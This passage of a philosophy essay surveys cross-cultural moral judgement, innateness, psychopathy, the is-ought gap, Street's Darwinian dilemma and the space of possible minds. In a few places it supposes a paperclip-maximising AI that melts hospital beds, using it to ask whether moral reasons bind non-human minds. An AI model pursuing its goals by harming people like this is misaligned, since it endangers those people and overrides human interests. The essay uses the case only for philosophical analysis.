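English law usually treats accidental killing more leniently than deliberate killing, and many psychologists have assumed that people everywhere judge in the same way. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants heard stories about someone who took another person's bag, hit somebody, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by mistake.

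People in every society took intentions into account, but to widely varying degrees. Intentions mattered most in the two Western societies and made little difference on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people judged accidental harm almost as severely as deliberate harm. The societies also differed in which circumstances they accepted as excuses and for which offences. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the emphasis on intention in large industrial societies may be a fairly recent product of culture.

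Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, found that Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. One explanation is that Yasawans have a norm against speculating about other people's thoughts. When the researchers first prompted them to consider what others were thinking, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. They could evidently use intentions in a moral judgement, but they did not usually do so. These results could support either the view that everyone shares one way of judging or the view that culture decides how people judge, depending on which result one thinks is more important.

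### A universal moral grammar

Some researchers think a common system underlies this variation, an idea they take from Noam Chomsky's theory of language. English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't state the rule it breaks. Chomsky argued that children could not learn such rules from what they hear unless they were born with much of the structure. By analogy, people who judge it wrong to push the man off the footbridge but can't explain why may be following unconscious principles. The legal philosopher John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser developed the best-known versions of this idea.

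Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, defends a version in which the whole species shares the same principles. One is a principle of altruism, under which an act is morally good only if the person directly intends to benefit someone. If Pawel dislikes Mio and helps her only to enjoy feeling like a nice person, he has not done anything admirable. Another is a principle of equal treatment. If Pawel could help four people in need but leaves one out on a whim, his kindness to the other three doesn't make the act good. A principle of respect forbids treating a person merely as a means, and Mahlmann thinks it best explains why people object to the push.

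To test such principles, researchers have to separate *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what people do with it on a given occasion. Loud techno music makes people worse at mathematics, but studying its effect wouldn't explain how the mind does mathematics. Mahlmann argues that self-interest, anger and bad smells can distort moral judgements in the same way. He therefore prefers to study judgements that people make calmly and impartially, often about artificial cases that stir little political feeling, and thinks opinions about abortion would be a hopeless place to start.

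The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but it can make the theory too easy to defend. If people judge as the theory predicts, this counts as evidence of their competence, and if they don't, something must have interfered with their performance. To make the theory testable, its defenders have to say in advance what would interfere, then show that the disagreement disappears when they remove it. McNamara and colleagues came close to doing this in Fiji. If the Yasawans had still judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts no matter how much they thought about other people's minds, that would have been strong evidence against an innate rule that intentions matter most.

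In the Loop version of the trolley problem, the one person's body stops the trolley, so the bystander uses that person as a means, as in the Footbridge case. If a ban on using people as means fully explained people's judgements, they would object to both cases about equally. In the figures from Awad and colleagues, acceptance falls by 9 percentage points from Switch to Loop and by another 21 from Loop to Footbridge. Most of the difference between Switch and Footbridge must therefore have another source. Mikhail can point to a separate rule against battery, or hitting people without their consent, which the push would break. Others think people are simply more reluctant to kill with their own muscles. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested this in 45 countries and found the effect of muscular force in every group of cultures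 they studied. The evidence that force matters more when the harm is a means to an end was inconclusive outside the West.

The theory would also lose much of its support if children could learn the rules from ordinary experience. People usually judge that doing harm is worse than letting it happen, and *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Shaun Nichols and colleagues, 2016) showed that a learner could work out this rule from a few examples. The rule can seem innate because adults rarely explain it to children. Suppose a child hears adults scold people for knocking over a vase, tearing a book and breaking a cup. If the rule also covered failing to prevent such things, she would expect to hear adults scold people for that too. The longer she goes without hearing it, the more likely it is that the rule covers only what people do themselves. So the rule need not be innate, but the child must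 be good at learning from what she doesn't hear.

Even if all of Mahlmann's principles are innate, people who share them could still disagree about many moral questions. He says that political struggles over equality have rarely been about whether to treat equals equally. The parties disagreed about who counted as an equal, and whether noble birth or simply being human gave a person rights.

### Infants who prefer helpers

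Studies of infants may test innateness more directly, because infants have had little time to learn a culture's rules. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had infants watch a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

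To check whether infants simply preferred upward movement, the researchers repeated the test with an object that had no eyes and did not move by itself, and the infants showed no preference. In another version, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer, which suggests that they liked the helper and disliked the hinderer.

Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Damian Scarf and colleagues argued in 2012 that the infants might have liked the helper because the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, the infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues replied that the eyes of Scarf's climber did not stay pointed at the top of the hill, so the infants may not have understood that it was trying to get there.

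A consortium of laboratories called ManyBabies then ran a much larger test, reported in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. Using the same preregistered procedure, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants. The analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Only 49.34% of the infants chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage was reliably different from chance.

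This is much better evidence than the 2007 study of 28 infants, so the hill experiment no longer supports an innate preference for helpers. Infants may still have that preference but fail to follow this particular scene, or they may develop it a little later. Alessandra Geraci and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025) that infants about five days old looked longer at scenes of helping than of hindering. But newborns might look longer at helping for many reasons, and other laboratories need to repeat this finding too.

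Even a firm preference for the helper would not have amounted to a moral judgement. An infant who reaches for the helper might think that the hinderer did wrong, or might merely like the helper more, a possibility Bloom illustrates with ice cream. The original researchers recognised this and suggested only that such a preference might be a foundation for later moral thought. The failure to replicate it doesn't affect the evidence that adults everywhere approve of helping, but it makes it harder to say whether their approval is innate or exists because every society has good reasons to teach its children to help.

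### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsive behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. After interviewing a person and studying their records, a trained assessor scores them 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 traits. A total of 30 or more is the usual threshold in North America. Psychopaths have human minds, often intelligent ones, but seem hardly moved by other people's suffering. They don't disprove the claim that moral feeling is a human universal, because a universal only has to appear in every society, not in every person.

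Philosophers disagree about what such people lack. They might not really understand that cruelty is wrong, just as some colour-blind people know that ripe tomatoes are called red but can't see the colour. That would suggest moral knowledge depends on feeling, as sentimentalists believe. Or they might know that cruelty is wrong but have no motive to avoid it. In that case a person could accept a moral truth without being moved by it, which is roughly what Hume thought would happen if morality were a matter of reason alone.

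The first influential experiment supported the view that psychopaths lack moral knowledge. Young children already distinguish between moral rules and conventions. They say it would be fine to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but still wrong to hit another child. James Blair (1995), in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, compared ten psychopaths in secure British hospitals with ten other offenders. The other offenders made the distinction, but the psychopaths did not. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions. Instead, they said it was wrong to break either kind of rule, even with permission. He suggested that they may have been trying to convince the staff that they had reformed.

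In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick out which, so a prisoner would gain nothing by condemning everything. Those with high psychopathy scores did about as well as those with low ones, although some traits, and lower intelligence, were associated with worse results. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) had found that 14 psychopaths judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and they gave their conclusion in their paper's title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*.

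Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) combined the results of 23 studies in *Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?* and found that people with higher psychopathy scores gave slightly unusual answers to moral questions. The correlations were 0.16 for decisions about dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, so differences in psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers. One would expect a far bigger effect if psychopaths were blind to morality.

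These results favour the view that psychopaths mainly lack the motive. They don't settle the matter, because the tests ask people to sort acts into right and wrong, and a psychopath could do this by remembering which acts make other people angry. They would then be using "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". We can't tell from the answers alone whether someone means it this way, and it is hard to think of a questionnaire that would show it.

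Moral judgements and motives can also diverge in people who are not psychopaths. Smith and Kurzban cite a study in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet judged the two acts equally wrong. Moral judgements give ordinary people some motivation, though other feelings can be much stronger, while in psychopaths that motivation seems to be weak or absent.

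Psychopaths may not lack empathy altogether. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain areas involved in a person's own feelings and actions became active in the other men as they watched, but much less so in the psychopaths. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. This fits Tooby and Cosmides's view that people can have the same mental machinery even if some seldom use it. However, a scan can't show that the psychopaths felt pity, and someone who can share a victim's pain at will might use that ability only to make more effective threats.

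## Whether shared feelings can support an "ought"

Even if the evidence showed that infants everywhere prefer helpers, that every society ranks its duties in the same order, and that nobody has ever lacked pity, we could still ask why people ought to act on their feelings.

Hume described the difficulty in one paragraph of the *Treatise*. In every system of morality he had read, the author began by proving that God exists or by describing human life, using sentences with "is" or "is not". Then suddenly every sentence contained an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume thought that readers hardly notice this change but that a great deal depends on it. An "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so authors should explain how they can deduce it from sentences of an entirely different kind, but he found that they usually don't.

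Hume asked for an explanation of how an "ought" could be deduced from an "is". He wrote that the deduction "seems altogether inconceivable", but scholars disagree about whether he meant that it was impossible. Later philosophers turned his request into the general claim, called the *is-ought gap*, that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely factual premises.

In the paragraph before, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. However hard you look at the murder itself, he argues, you find only passions, motives, choices and thoughts. You find the vice when you turn to your own disapproval, which is also a fact, though one that you feel and don't discover by reasoning. If everyone felt the same disapproval, we might hope to argue from that fact:

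1. All humans recoil from this act.
2. So no one ought to do it.

The premise could be true and the conclusion false. Before anaesthetics, a surgeon who had to amputate a crushed leg may have felt as much horror as anyone watching, but he still ought to have gone ahead. To be valid, the argument needs a *bridge premise*, which links a fact to an "ought". Here it would be "If all humans recoil from an act, no one ought to do it." Anthropologists could establish that people recoil, but they couldn't establish the bridge premise in the same way, because it is about what people ought to do.

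### Prior's tea-drinkers

Logicians have found it hard to say exactly what the gap is. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that some valid arguments cross it. Charles Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives a simple version. If tea-drinking is common in England, then it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either-or sentence is true whenever one of its halves is.

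If we start instead from the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and add the either-or sentence as a second premise, it follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Prior asks whether the either-or sentence is a moral claim. If it is, we deduced a moral claim from a plain fact about tea. If it isn't, we deduced that all New Zealanders ought to be shot from two non-moral premises.

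Nobody could learn their duties this way. If tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whatever it says about New Zealanders, and Pigden points out that "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" would do just as well. If tea-drinking is uncommon, the sentence can be true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, so nobody would accept it without already believing that. But stating the is-ought gap in a way that excludes both tricks is harder.

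Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, does this with models. A model is a simplified picture of how things might be, and an argument is invalid if some model makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Each of Russell's models contains a set of possible worlds, including the actual one, and counts some of them as "superb". "People ought to keep their promises" is true in a model if they keep them in every superb world. Russell then keeps the facts fixed and changes only which worlds count as superb. If such a change can turn a true sentence false, the sentence is normative. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, because it becomes false once a superb world contains a New Zealander whom nobody has shot. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is descriptive, because it stays true whichever worlds count as superb.

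She proves that a normative conclusion never follows from descriptive premises unless the truth of the premises makes the conclusion true on every choice of superb worlds. Suppose the premises are true and some change in the superb worlds would make the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. This gives a model with true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

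The "unless" clause covers the argument from tea's popularity, because if tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whatever the ideals are. The argument for shooting New Zealanders doesn't cross the is-ought gap, because its premises are normative when taken together, since a change of ideals can make the either-or sentence false if tea-drinking is uncommon.

The inference from "all humans recoil from this act" to "no one ought to do it" fails Russell's test. We can keep every fact about human horror the same and count a world in which somebody performs the act as superb. All humans still recoil from the act, but it is no longer true that no one ought to do it.

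One valid inference from facts to claims about duty matters for arguments about human nature. Many philosophers accept that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. So if you can't swim out to a drowning child, you have no duty to. Facts about human psychology could rule out duties in the same way. If humans were unable to love a stranger's child as much as their own, none of them would have a duty to do so. But finding something hard is different from being unable to do it, and a mind without the human limitation wouldn't have that excuse.

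Russell uses the same method to prove that no claim about the future follows from claims about the past, with a similar exception. Pigden points out that nobody concludes from this that claims about the future can't be true, so the is-ought gap gives no reason to think moral claims can't be true. People form reasonable beliefs about tomorrow's weather from past weather, although they can't deduce them. Shared feelings might likewise support a moral conclusion without entailing it.

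The American philosopher John Searle tried to cross the gap without any logical trick in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). In his example, Jones tells Smith, in ordinary circumstances, that he hereby promises to pay him five dollars. Jones has then made a promise, and promising means taking on an obligation, so other things being equal he ought to pay. Critics replied that this shows only what Jones ought to do by the rules of promising. A historian can report that an insulted officer ought to fight by the rules of duelling, without thinking that anyone really ought to have fought a duel. To conclude that Jones really ought to pay, we have to add that people ought to honour the practice of promising. Even if Searle is right, his argument applies only to people who have promised something, so it doesn't show that a shared feeling such as horror creates an obligation.

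### What everyone feels is wrong

The simplest bridge premise is that an act is wrong if all humans feel that it is. This gives the right answer about torturing children for fun, but it would also make any other act wrong if everyone happened to feel that it was. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street lists among the most widespread human judgements that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish the person who did it. She also thinks people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. If everyone felt that it was wrong to let an enemy go unpunished, or to feed a foreigner's child before a neighbour's, the bridge premise would imply that both were wrong.

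A defender might reply that not everybody endorses these feelings. Knut Olav Skarsaune notes in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, and that most people he knows reject the idea that outsiders matter less. This is true, but if a few dissenters are enough to disqualify a feeling, a few psychopaths could disqualify the horror of cruelty. If it is enough that nearly everyone has the feeling, the desire for revenge may still qualify.

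The premise also depends on what people happen to feel at the time. If a drug in the water supply removed everyone's pity, nobody would feel that cruelty was wrong, and the premise would give us no grounds for condemning it. Yet putting the drug there seems terrible, partly because of the cruelty that would follow.

Hume made a related point in a footnote to the *Treatise*. William Wollaston had argued that all wrongdoing is a kind of falsehood, and that an ungrateful man in effect denies that anyone helped him. Hume considered whether ingratitude might imply this because people are generally grateful, so we assume that a man who injures someone never received a favour from him. He doubted that people are grateful enough to justify that assumption. Even if they were, he asked, is an exception to a general rule always criminal just because it is an exception? Somebody who lacked a universal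 feeling would be unusual, but we would need a further reason to call him wicked.

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, objected that instincts conflict. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he compared telling us to obey instinct with telling us to obey "people", since what people say conflicts too. His example in *Mere Christianity* (1952) is a man in danger who cries for help. You feel one impulse to help him and another to stay out of danger, and you also think you ought to help, even if that impulse is the weaker one. Lewis argued that whatever we use to judge between the impulses can't itself be one of them, just as the sheet music a pianist follows to know which note to play isn't one of the keys.

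Lewis took this as a sign of a moral law that does not come from human instinct. That doesn't follow, because the ranking might come from another human feeling. In Darwin's theory, for example, someone who stayed safely on the bank would later compare a brief fear with a lasting social instinct, and feel ashamed. But Lewis's objection still defeats the simple bridge premise. If everyone feels that it is wrong to abandon a parent and also that it is wrong to betray the group, then both choices are wrong under the premise, even when someone has to make one of them. A universal ranking would solve this, but the ethnographies suggest that some societies put family first and others put the group first.

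The premise that certain acts are wrong doesn't specify for whom. We could read it as covering the paperclip maximiser, but that reading wouldn't explain why human feelings should have authority over a mind that doesn't share them.

### What people would feel under ideal conditions

A better bridge premise is that "wrong" *means* what humans would disapprove of under ideal conditions, such as being calm and knowing all the facts. Colour words may work like this. A tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, even if it looks grey at dusk. Hume had already compared vice to colours, but he said that people who call an act vicious mean only that they feel blame. Adding ideal conditions makes it easier to explain how people can be wrong. Villagers who hate foreigners because they believe foreigners poison the wells are making a moral mistake if they would stop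 hating them once they knew the truth.

If this definition is correct, facts about human psychology do lead to moral conclusions. The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued against such definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903). We can know that calm, well-informed people would disapprove of an act and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong, but we can't sensibly ask whether a bachelor is married. The argument isn't decisive, because people could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O before chemists discovered that it is.

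Specifying the ideal conditions is harder. If the judges only have to be calm and well informed, some of them might still not care about strangers. If we also require them to be impartial and kind, we have assumed that impartiality and kindness are good instead of showing it from human feelings. Ideal judges might also disagree. Confucius and Xunzi could know everything about a father who has stolen a sheep and still differ over whether his son should report him. In that case, either no verdict follows from the premise or a different one follows for each of them.

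Street accepts something like this last result in a view she sketches but doesn't defend at length. On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on which of her judgements would survive in *reflective equilibrium*, the state she would reach by adjusting her judgements until they fitted one another and the facts. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve less is mistaken if he would give up that judgement in the process, but otherwise he isn't, however unpleasant we find him.

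The drug in the water is still a problem, because calm, well-informed people without pity might not disapprove of cruelty. We could reply that "wrong" refers to what humans as they actually are would disapprove of. This move, which philosophers call "rigidifying", lets us say that cruelty would still be wrong after everyone had taken the drug. But the drugged people could tie their word "wrong" to their own reactions in the same way. Street argues that two groups like this would be talking past each other, and no independent standard would show that either had made a mistake.

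Under this definition, humans can truthfully say that the maximiser does wrong when it melts the hospital beds. The maximiser could even agree, just as a colour-blind person can agree that tomatoes are red. But it would only be agreeing about how humans react, which might give it no reason to care about their disapproval.

### Ends people already have

We could avoid these disputes by starting from what an agent wants. The bridge premise would then be that people ought to do what serves the ends they already have. If you want to catch the eight o'clock train and the station is half an hour away, you ought to leave by half past seven. Hume's account of practical mistakes fits this kind of "ought". A man might see fruit in the distance and wrongly think it delicious, or choose a bad way of reaching it. Hume says these are the only kinds of error that can enter into reasoning about actions,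 and he regards both as misfortunes rather than vices.

This premise can support much of ordinary morality. Most people want friends, want their children to be safe and don't want to feel guilty, so they usually have good reasons to keep their word. Philippa Foot argued in *Moral Beliefs* (1958) that people need virtues such as courage and temperance whatever they want, much as they need hands and eyes. But a burglar also needs courage, and Foot's argument is less convincing for justice, which often benefits other people and leaves the just person worse off.

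The premise also implies that people with bad ends ought to do bad things. A poisoner whose victim is recovering ought, in this sense, to have used more poison. Some philosophers therefore say that rationality only requires us to take the means *or* give up the end. The poisoner can then comply by giving up murder, but a father could equally comply by ceasing to care about his children. The premise gives us no way to tell which of them should change his mind.

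This bridge premise applies to any mind that has ends, including the maximiser, so it covers more minds than the premises about human feelings do. But it implies that the maximiser ought to melt the beds unless the staff would stop it. It also doesn't depend on humans sharing their feelings. If only one person in the world felt pity, she would have just as much reason to act on it. Everyone else's pity gives a person without pity no reason to act kindly, unless he wants their good opinion or fears what they might do to him.

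### Agreement as evidence

The remaining bridge premise doesn't say that shared feelings make anything right or wrong. It says that universal agreement is *evidence* of moral truth, as when several witnesses who have never met describe the same getaway car. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the agreement would be if the claim were false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if true ÷ chance of agreement if false).

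If the witnesses had a 90% chance of agreeing on a description when it was correct and a 10% chance when it was wrong, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is correct by nine. If they all copied their statements from the same newspaper, they would have agreed whether or not the newspaper was right, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the newspaper's report.

This premise could support a morality for all minds. If human feelings help us discover a truth that doesn't depend on them, that truth might also apply to the maximiser, though it might not influence what the maximiser does. Hume said that anyone who wants moral laws to be "obligatory on every rational mind" must also prove that they would influence the will of every well-disposed mind that understood them. Many moral realists would be satisfied if the laws merely applied. But they have to show that people's shared feelings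 are more like independent pieces of evidence than repetitions from a single source, which might be natural selection.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that evolution leaves realists without a good account of how human values relate to the moral truth. Her target is wider than morality and includes every claim about what is valuable or what people have reason to do. The argument has five premises:

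1. If realism is correct, some truths about value hold independently of all human desires, feelings and value judgements.
2. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
3. Either this influence is related to the independent truths or it isn't.
4. If it isn't, most human value judgements are probably wrong.
5. If it is, humans must value what they do because their ancestors had more descendants if they could detect the truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.

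Street concludes that realism is false. She thinks the truth about value depends on what creatures value, so she doesn't conclude that people are wrong to love their children.

To support the second premise, Street points out that people everywhere tend to value their own survival, favour their children and repay kindness. They could instead have seen a kindness as a reason to hurt whoever had done it, but creatures that thought this way would have had few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street argues that selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these influenced people's full moral judgements. She doesn't claim that the judgements themselves are inherited. She suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's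 infants, and their considered moral views would be different too.

Street admits that this history is speculative, and the failure to replicate the hill experiment with infants suggests that researchers know little about which responses are innate. But realists gain little if people learn their values instead. Street thinks the same problem arises for any good scientific explanation of human values that doesn't mention moral truths. For example, parents might teach children to share simply because families that share get on better.

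Her argument for the fourth premise compares someone who relies on natural selection to reach the moral truth with a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could reply that humans can correct their course by reasoning. Street answers that people can test a value judgement only against their other value judgements, together with the facts. If evolution has distorted nearly all of those judgements, the ones people use as a test are likely to be distorted too.

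The fifth premise compares two explanations of why people think they should care for their children. On the "tracking account", this belief is true, and ancestors who could see its truth did better. On Street's "adaptive link account", the belief led ancestors to look after their children, so they left more descendants. The judgement worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street's account is simpler because it does not need any moral truths. It also covers cases that the tracking account can't, such as people's tendency to favour their own group. Many realists regard this tendency as a prejudice, so it is odd that selection produced it if selection also gave people a sense of moral truth.

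Some realists say that moral facts are natural facts, perhaps about what makes people flourish, and that our ancestors could have learned to notice them as they noticed predators. Street replies that we would have to rely on our existing value judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, so we would face the dilemma again. Others suggest that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, like the ability to do astrophysics. Street thinks that such a specialised ability is no more likely to arise by accident than an eye. Her reply assumes that moral insight is specialised, which many realists would deny. They think people understand that suffering matters with the same intelligence they use for everything else.

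### The reply from pain

Pain may be the best case for the realist. It seems bad in itself, whatever anyone thinks about it, and it is easy to see why we evolved to feel pain from burns and broken bones. Street's answer depends on what pain is. If a sensation can be a pain even when the person doesn't mind it, then a patient with a broken leg might take a drug that made him enjoy the pain. He would have other reasons to let the leg heal, but it is hard to see why the sensation itself would give him one. If a sensation is a pain only when the person minds it, then its badness depends on that person's attitude, which the realist denies.

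Skarsaune thinks that Street has defined realism unfairly. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit claimed that the badness of pain was independent of anyone's *beliefs* about whether it was bad. Someone in agony can't make it harmless by believing that it is. But these realists never claimed that the badness of pain was also independent of the sufferer's dislike of it.

Skarsaune then offers realists a way for evolved beliefs about value to be true without evolution having tracked the truth. Evolution made people enjoy food, sex, company and their children's welfare, and so led them to value these things. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then by making eating pleasant, selection both made it good for people and led them to believe it was good. If pleasure and pain don't matter in this way, a large share of ordinary value judgements are false, including the belief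 that we have a reason to take aspirin for a headache. Skarsaune doesn't count that against realism, because anyone who thought pain didn't matter would have to say the same.

Street had already objected to a similar reply from the philosopher David Copp in 2008, because it assumes the values whose reliability is in question. The lion-like people could also assume that killing other men's infants was good, and conclude that evolution had guided them well. A realist can answer that we have to assume something to check any human faculty, as when we use our eyes to check our eyes, and that the badness of agony is a safer assumption than most. But we mention lions when we explain why people believe in them, whereas Street can explain why people believe that pain is bad without assuming that it is.

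Even if Skarsaune is right, his argument gives limited support to a morality of shared feelings. He argues only that realists can answer Street whether or not pain is usually bad, and by "bad" he means bad *for the person who feels it*. If pain is bad in that sense, the patients in the hospital have a reason to want to stay in their beds, but the maximiser doesn't yet have a reason to leave them there. He also admits that returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruism and slighting outsiders seem unrelated to pleasure and pain. He thinks evolution affects these attitudes less, and may have pushed some of them away from the truth. But they include several of the best candidates for universal moral responses, so his reply gives less support to duties such as returning a favour than to the value of pleasure.

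### Companions in guilt

Realists can also argue that the dilemma would discredit too much. Evolution shaped the whole human mind, including the parts people use for arithmetic, logic and science. If its influence undermines ethics, perhaps it also undermines those subjects, and therefore the theory of evolution. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. Sidgwick gave an early version when he compared the history of conscience with that of mathematics.

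Street answers that false beliefs about the surroundings were dangerous, since an animal that couldn't tell whether a predator was coming would soon have been eaten. Richard Joyce, another critic of realism, extended this answer to arithmetic in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). In his example, our ancestors see one lion go behind a bush and then another. Those who believe that one and one make two stay away until both have left, and we can't explain why this belief helps them without assuming that it is true.

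Justin Clarke-Doane challenged this in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012). He argued that the explanation requires two lions behind the bush but doesn't require the *number* two to exist as an abstract object. Evolution might therefore have produced the same beliefs about arithmetic even if there were no numbers. This could mean that moral realism is no harder to defend than mathematical realism, or that both are doubtful. The argument doesn't give us a positive reason to trust moral feelings.

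Terence Cuneo chose a closer companion to morality in *The Normative Web* (2007). People think they ought to believe what the evidence supports, and this is an "ought" too. If no such requirements exist, nobody has any reason to believe Street's argument. She suggests in a note that her dilemma does extend to reasons for belief, so she can't exempt them. But she can say that they exist and, like moral reasons, depend on the attitudes of the person who has them, and that her readers do care about evidence. This is consistent, but if a mind didn't care about evidence at all, Street couldn't say that it was ignoring reasons that hold for everyone.

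Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept much of the Darwinian argument and use it to decide which moral beliefs to trust. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), they argue that evolution easily explains why people favour their own children and their own group, so these feelings are poor evidence of moral truth. Evolution doesn't so easily explain Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's, since acting on it would often have helped competitors. They think people accept the principle because they can see by reason that it is true. Street would probably answer that people reached it by extending the sympathy they already felt for relatives and friends. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, the feelings that everyone shares are among the least reliable guides to moral truth, and the best evidence comes from a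 principle that most people find hard to live by.

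## The space of possible minds and the limits of argument

If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that people accept Sidgwick's principle through reason alone, perhaps an argument could persuade the paperclip maximiser to accept it too, even though the maximiser has no sympathy to appeal to. Whether an argument could persuade every mind depends partly on what minds are possible.

### From Sloman's survey to Yudkowsky's map

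The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman gave the subject its name in his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds". As Philip Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman began from the variety of minds that already exist. Adults differ from infants, and humans from chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Even identical computers behave very differently when they run different programs. Sloman wanted researchers to list what different systems can do, starting with ones as simple as a thermostat, and then work out which mechanisms explain the differences, instead of looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, lists some of the divisions Sloman proposed, such as whether a system can model other minds and whether it can put off pursuing a goal.

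Sloman told Ball that other researchers had largely ignored his ideas, but the phrase "space of possible minds" caught on. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, uses it to cover alien minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence that people might build.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky drew a map of *mind design space*, the set of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because a sexually reproducing species can't vary much in its complex machinery. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that might be much cleverer than ours but we would still recognise as people. A larger region contains whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map includes artificial intelligences stranger than any of these. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they were a species, because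 two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

Yampolskiy tried to prove that the space of possible minds is infinite. He treats a mind as a program and a program as a string of 0s and 1s, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. He also counts two minds as different if they differ in a single piece of knowledge. If a mind has a favourite number, then a copy whose favourite number is one higher is a different mind, and you can repeat this forever. But the proof doesn't show that minds differ in ways that would support Yudkowsky's claim that no argument would convince every mind. That claim requires minds that respond differently to the same argument, and an endless series of people who differed only in their favourite numbers might all agree about cruelty.

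### The man under the transistor

A *universally compelling argument* is one that every possible mind would accept on hearing it. Yudkowsky denies that there are any in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). His reasoning has four steps:

1. A mind is a physical system, so whenever it accepts an argument, something physical happens inside it.
2. For any physical system that accepts an argument, there could be another that hears the same argument and does not accept it.
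3. So for every argument, there could be a mind that does not accept it.
4. So whether an argument is compelling depends on the mind that hears it, and not on the argument alone.

He illustrates the second step with an artificial mind in which a certain transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man behind a trapdoor under that transistor. When the transistor is about to put out +3 volts, the man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts, so the mind doesn't accept the argument. This breaks no law of physics, because the engineer put the man there. Someone who insists that the argument would convince this mind anyway has to imagine that a little blue woman, whom nobody put there, appears and strangles the grey man.

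Yudkowsky thinks people believe in universally compelling arguments because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the program and can overrule it. A computer has no second mind that decides whether to follow its program. If it did, an AI programmed to be cruel would set its programming aside once it heard the right argument. Programmers could write an AI that inspects its own code and rejects parts of it, but they would also have written the code that does the inspecting.

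Dualists believe that minds are not physical, so they would reject the first step. Rejecting it doesn't help much, because an immaterial soul would presumably accept or reject arguments according to its own nature, and other souls could have different natures. Dualists would have to show that every soul must contain the same reasonable core.

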